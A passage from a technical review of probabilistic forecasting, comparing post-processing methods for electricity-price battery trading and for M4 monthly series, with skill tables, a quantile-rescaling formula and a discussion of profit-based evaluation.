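|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast only | – | – | – | 90.4 | 83.0 |
| Errors from the fit | 18.67 | 15.67 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Historical simulation | 16.74 | 15.49 | 93.6 | 88.4 | 81.4 |
| QRM | 16.23 | 16.08 | 97.3 | 88.6 | 81.0 |
| Multiple Split | 16.42 | 14.32 | 94.7 | 90.9 | 85.5 |

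Once trading costs were included, QRM earned the least despite having the best price distributions, and the crude method earned the second most despite having the worst. Scores for the *profit* distributions match earnings better, though not perfectly, since historical simulation scored slightly better on profits than the crude method but earned less.

The independence assumption accounts for much of QRM's trouble. When a day is more expensive than expected, most of its hours are too, so the errors largely cancel when one hour's price is subtracted from another's. Suppose both errors have a standard deviation of 20 euros and a correlation of 0.7. The error in the price difference then has a standard deviation of 15.5 euros, but a forecaster who assumes independence gets 28.3. With an expected profit of 10 euros, the true probability of a loss is 26% and the assumed one 36%. A trader who accepts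 at most a 30% probability of loss would wrongly reject the trade. An NGR model fitted to each hour separately would have the same problem.

With no operating cost, the distributions added almost nothing to a point forecast, and in Spain the point forecast earned the most. With the operating cost of 40 euros, Multiple Split earned 2.5 percentage points more than the point forecast in Germany and 5.5 more in Spain, or about 1,600 and 1,400 euros respectively for one battery over three years. These profits somewhat overstate how well all the probabilistic methods did, because each method's profit is for the loss threshold that worked best over the test period.

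Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, object to ranking forecasts by profit at all. They mainly criticize a popular strategy that places limit orders at forecast quantiles. For example, the trader offers to buy in the cheapest hour at up to its 90% quantile and to sell in the most expensive hour at no less than its 10% quantile. If the forecasts are perfect and prices in the two hours are independent, both orders are filled on 81% of days. If a forecaster reports normal distributions that are 50% too wide, the limits are looser and both orders are filled on 95% of days. The worse forecast then earns more if the extra trades are profitable.

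Lipiecki and colleagues cite profit gains of up to 20% from trading on probabilistic forecasts, but both studies behind that figure used limit orders of this kind, so it may reflect the trading rule as much as the forecasts. Using the joint distribution of all hours removes the reward for exaggeration, but Hirsch and Ziel show that profit still distinguishes poorly between forecasts. A battery earns the same from any two forecasts that lead it to charge and discharge in the same hours, however different their distributions.

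### Monthly series

Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, ran a much broader test outside energy, using 14,407 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. The series cover economics, industry, finance and demography, and each is 27 years long. The last year was the test period, with forecasts one to 12 months ahead.

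The point forecasts came from three standard methods: Theta, which combines a trend line with a smoothed recent level; exponential smoothing, which gives recent months the most weight; and ARIMA, which predicts from past values and past errors. The software for each method also supplies a Gaussian distribution, with a formula for how its width grows with the horizon, and these Gaussians were the benchmark.

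Zaborowski and colleagues replaced them with four alternatives. Historical simulation and conformal prediction add past errors to the forecast. Quantile regression uses the single point forecast as its predictor, so it is QRM without the averaging. GARCH keeps the Gaussian distribution but lets its variance rise after large errors and then gradually fall.

They fitted each alternative in two ways. *Out-of-sample* calibration uses errors from real past forecasts, each made by a model fitted only to earlier months. *In-sample* calibration uses the errors of today's model on the data it was fitted to. Such errors are normally too small, so the researchers rescaled the distance of every quantile from the median:

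$$\tilde q_\tau=\hat q_{0.5}+(\hat q_\tau-\hat q_{0.5})\,\frac{\hat\varsigma_h}{\bar\varsigma},$$

where $\bar\varsigma$ is the standard deviation of the in-sample errors and $\hat\varsigma_h$ the base model's own estimate for $h$ months ahead. If the median is 100, the 95% quantile 110 and the ratio 2.5, the rescaled quantile is 125.

The table gives the CRPS skill over the Gaussian benchmark in percent, averaged over horizons, with in-sample calibration first and out-of-sample second.

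| Method | Theta | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 2.56 / 2.33 | 3.14 / 1.79 | 3.67 / 3.37 |
| Historical simulation | 3.10 / 2.58 | 3.25 / 1.76 | 3.52 / 3.15 |
| Quantile regression | 4.59 / 3.48 | 0.52 / 2.30 | 4.53 / 3.91 |
| GARCH | 2.08 / 1.15 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 2.67 / 1.78 |

Every variant beat the benchmark on average, by up to 4.6%. Quantile regression was best for Theta and ARIMA but did poorly for exponential smoothing with in-sample errors, and the study gives no specific reason. For Theta, the in-sample version ranked first at all 12 horizons. For ARIMA, GARCH did well in the first months, and quantile regression led at medium and long horizons. For exponential smoothing, the out-of-sample version of quantile regression beat the in-sample version at every horizon and ranked first three months ahead, but conformal prediction and historical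 simulation led from six months on.

In-sample calibration won 11 of the 12 comparisons, which runs against the usual advice. The comparison was slightly uneven, because out-of-sample calibration had 72 fewer months of data to calibrate on. Its oldest errors also came from models fitted to as little as six years of data, so they may have been larger than those of a model fitted to 26 years. In-sample calibration also takes far less computing time. By the study's timings, rebuilding the past ARIMA forecasts for all 14,407 series would take one processor thread about 33 days, against four and a half hours for a single fit to each. A forecaster who has kept an archive of old forecasts doesn't need to rebuild them.

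Historical simulation keeps the benchmark's point forecast but replaces its Gaussian with the observed errors, which also removes any average bias. This improved accuracy by about 3% with each base model. Quantile regression can also let the centre and width change with the level of the forecast, which added another 1 to 1.5 percentage points for Theta and ARIMA. NGR with $d=0$ could correct the centre in the same way but would keep the Gaussian shape, so it might recover part of the gain.

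Zaborowski and colleagues post-processed each base model (Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA) separately, so their comparison did not use the disagreement among the three forecasts. These forecasts form a three-member ensemble for every series, with 240 months of real past forecasts and outcomes.
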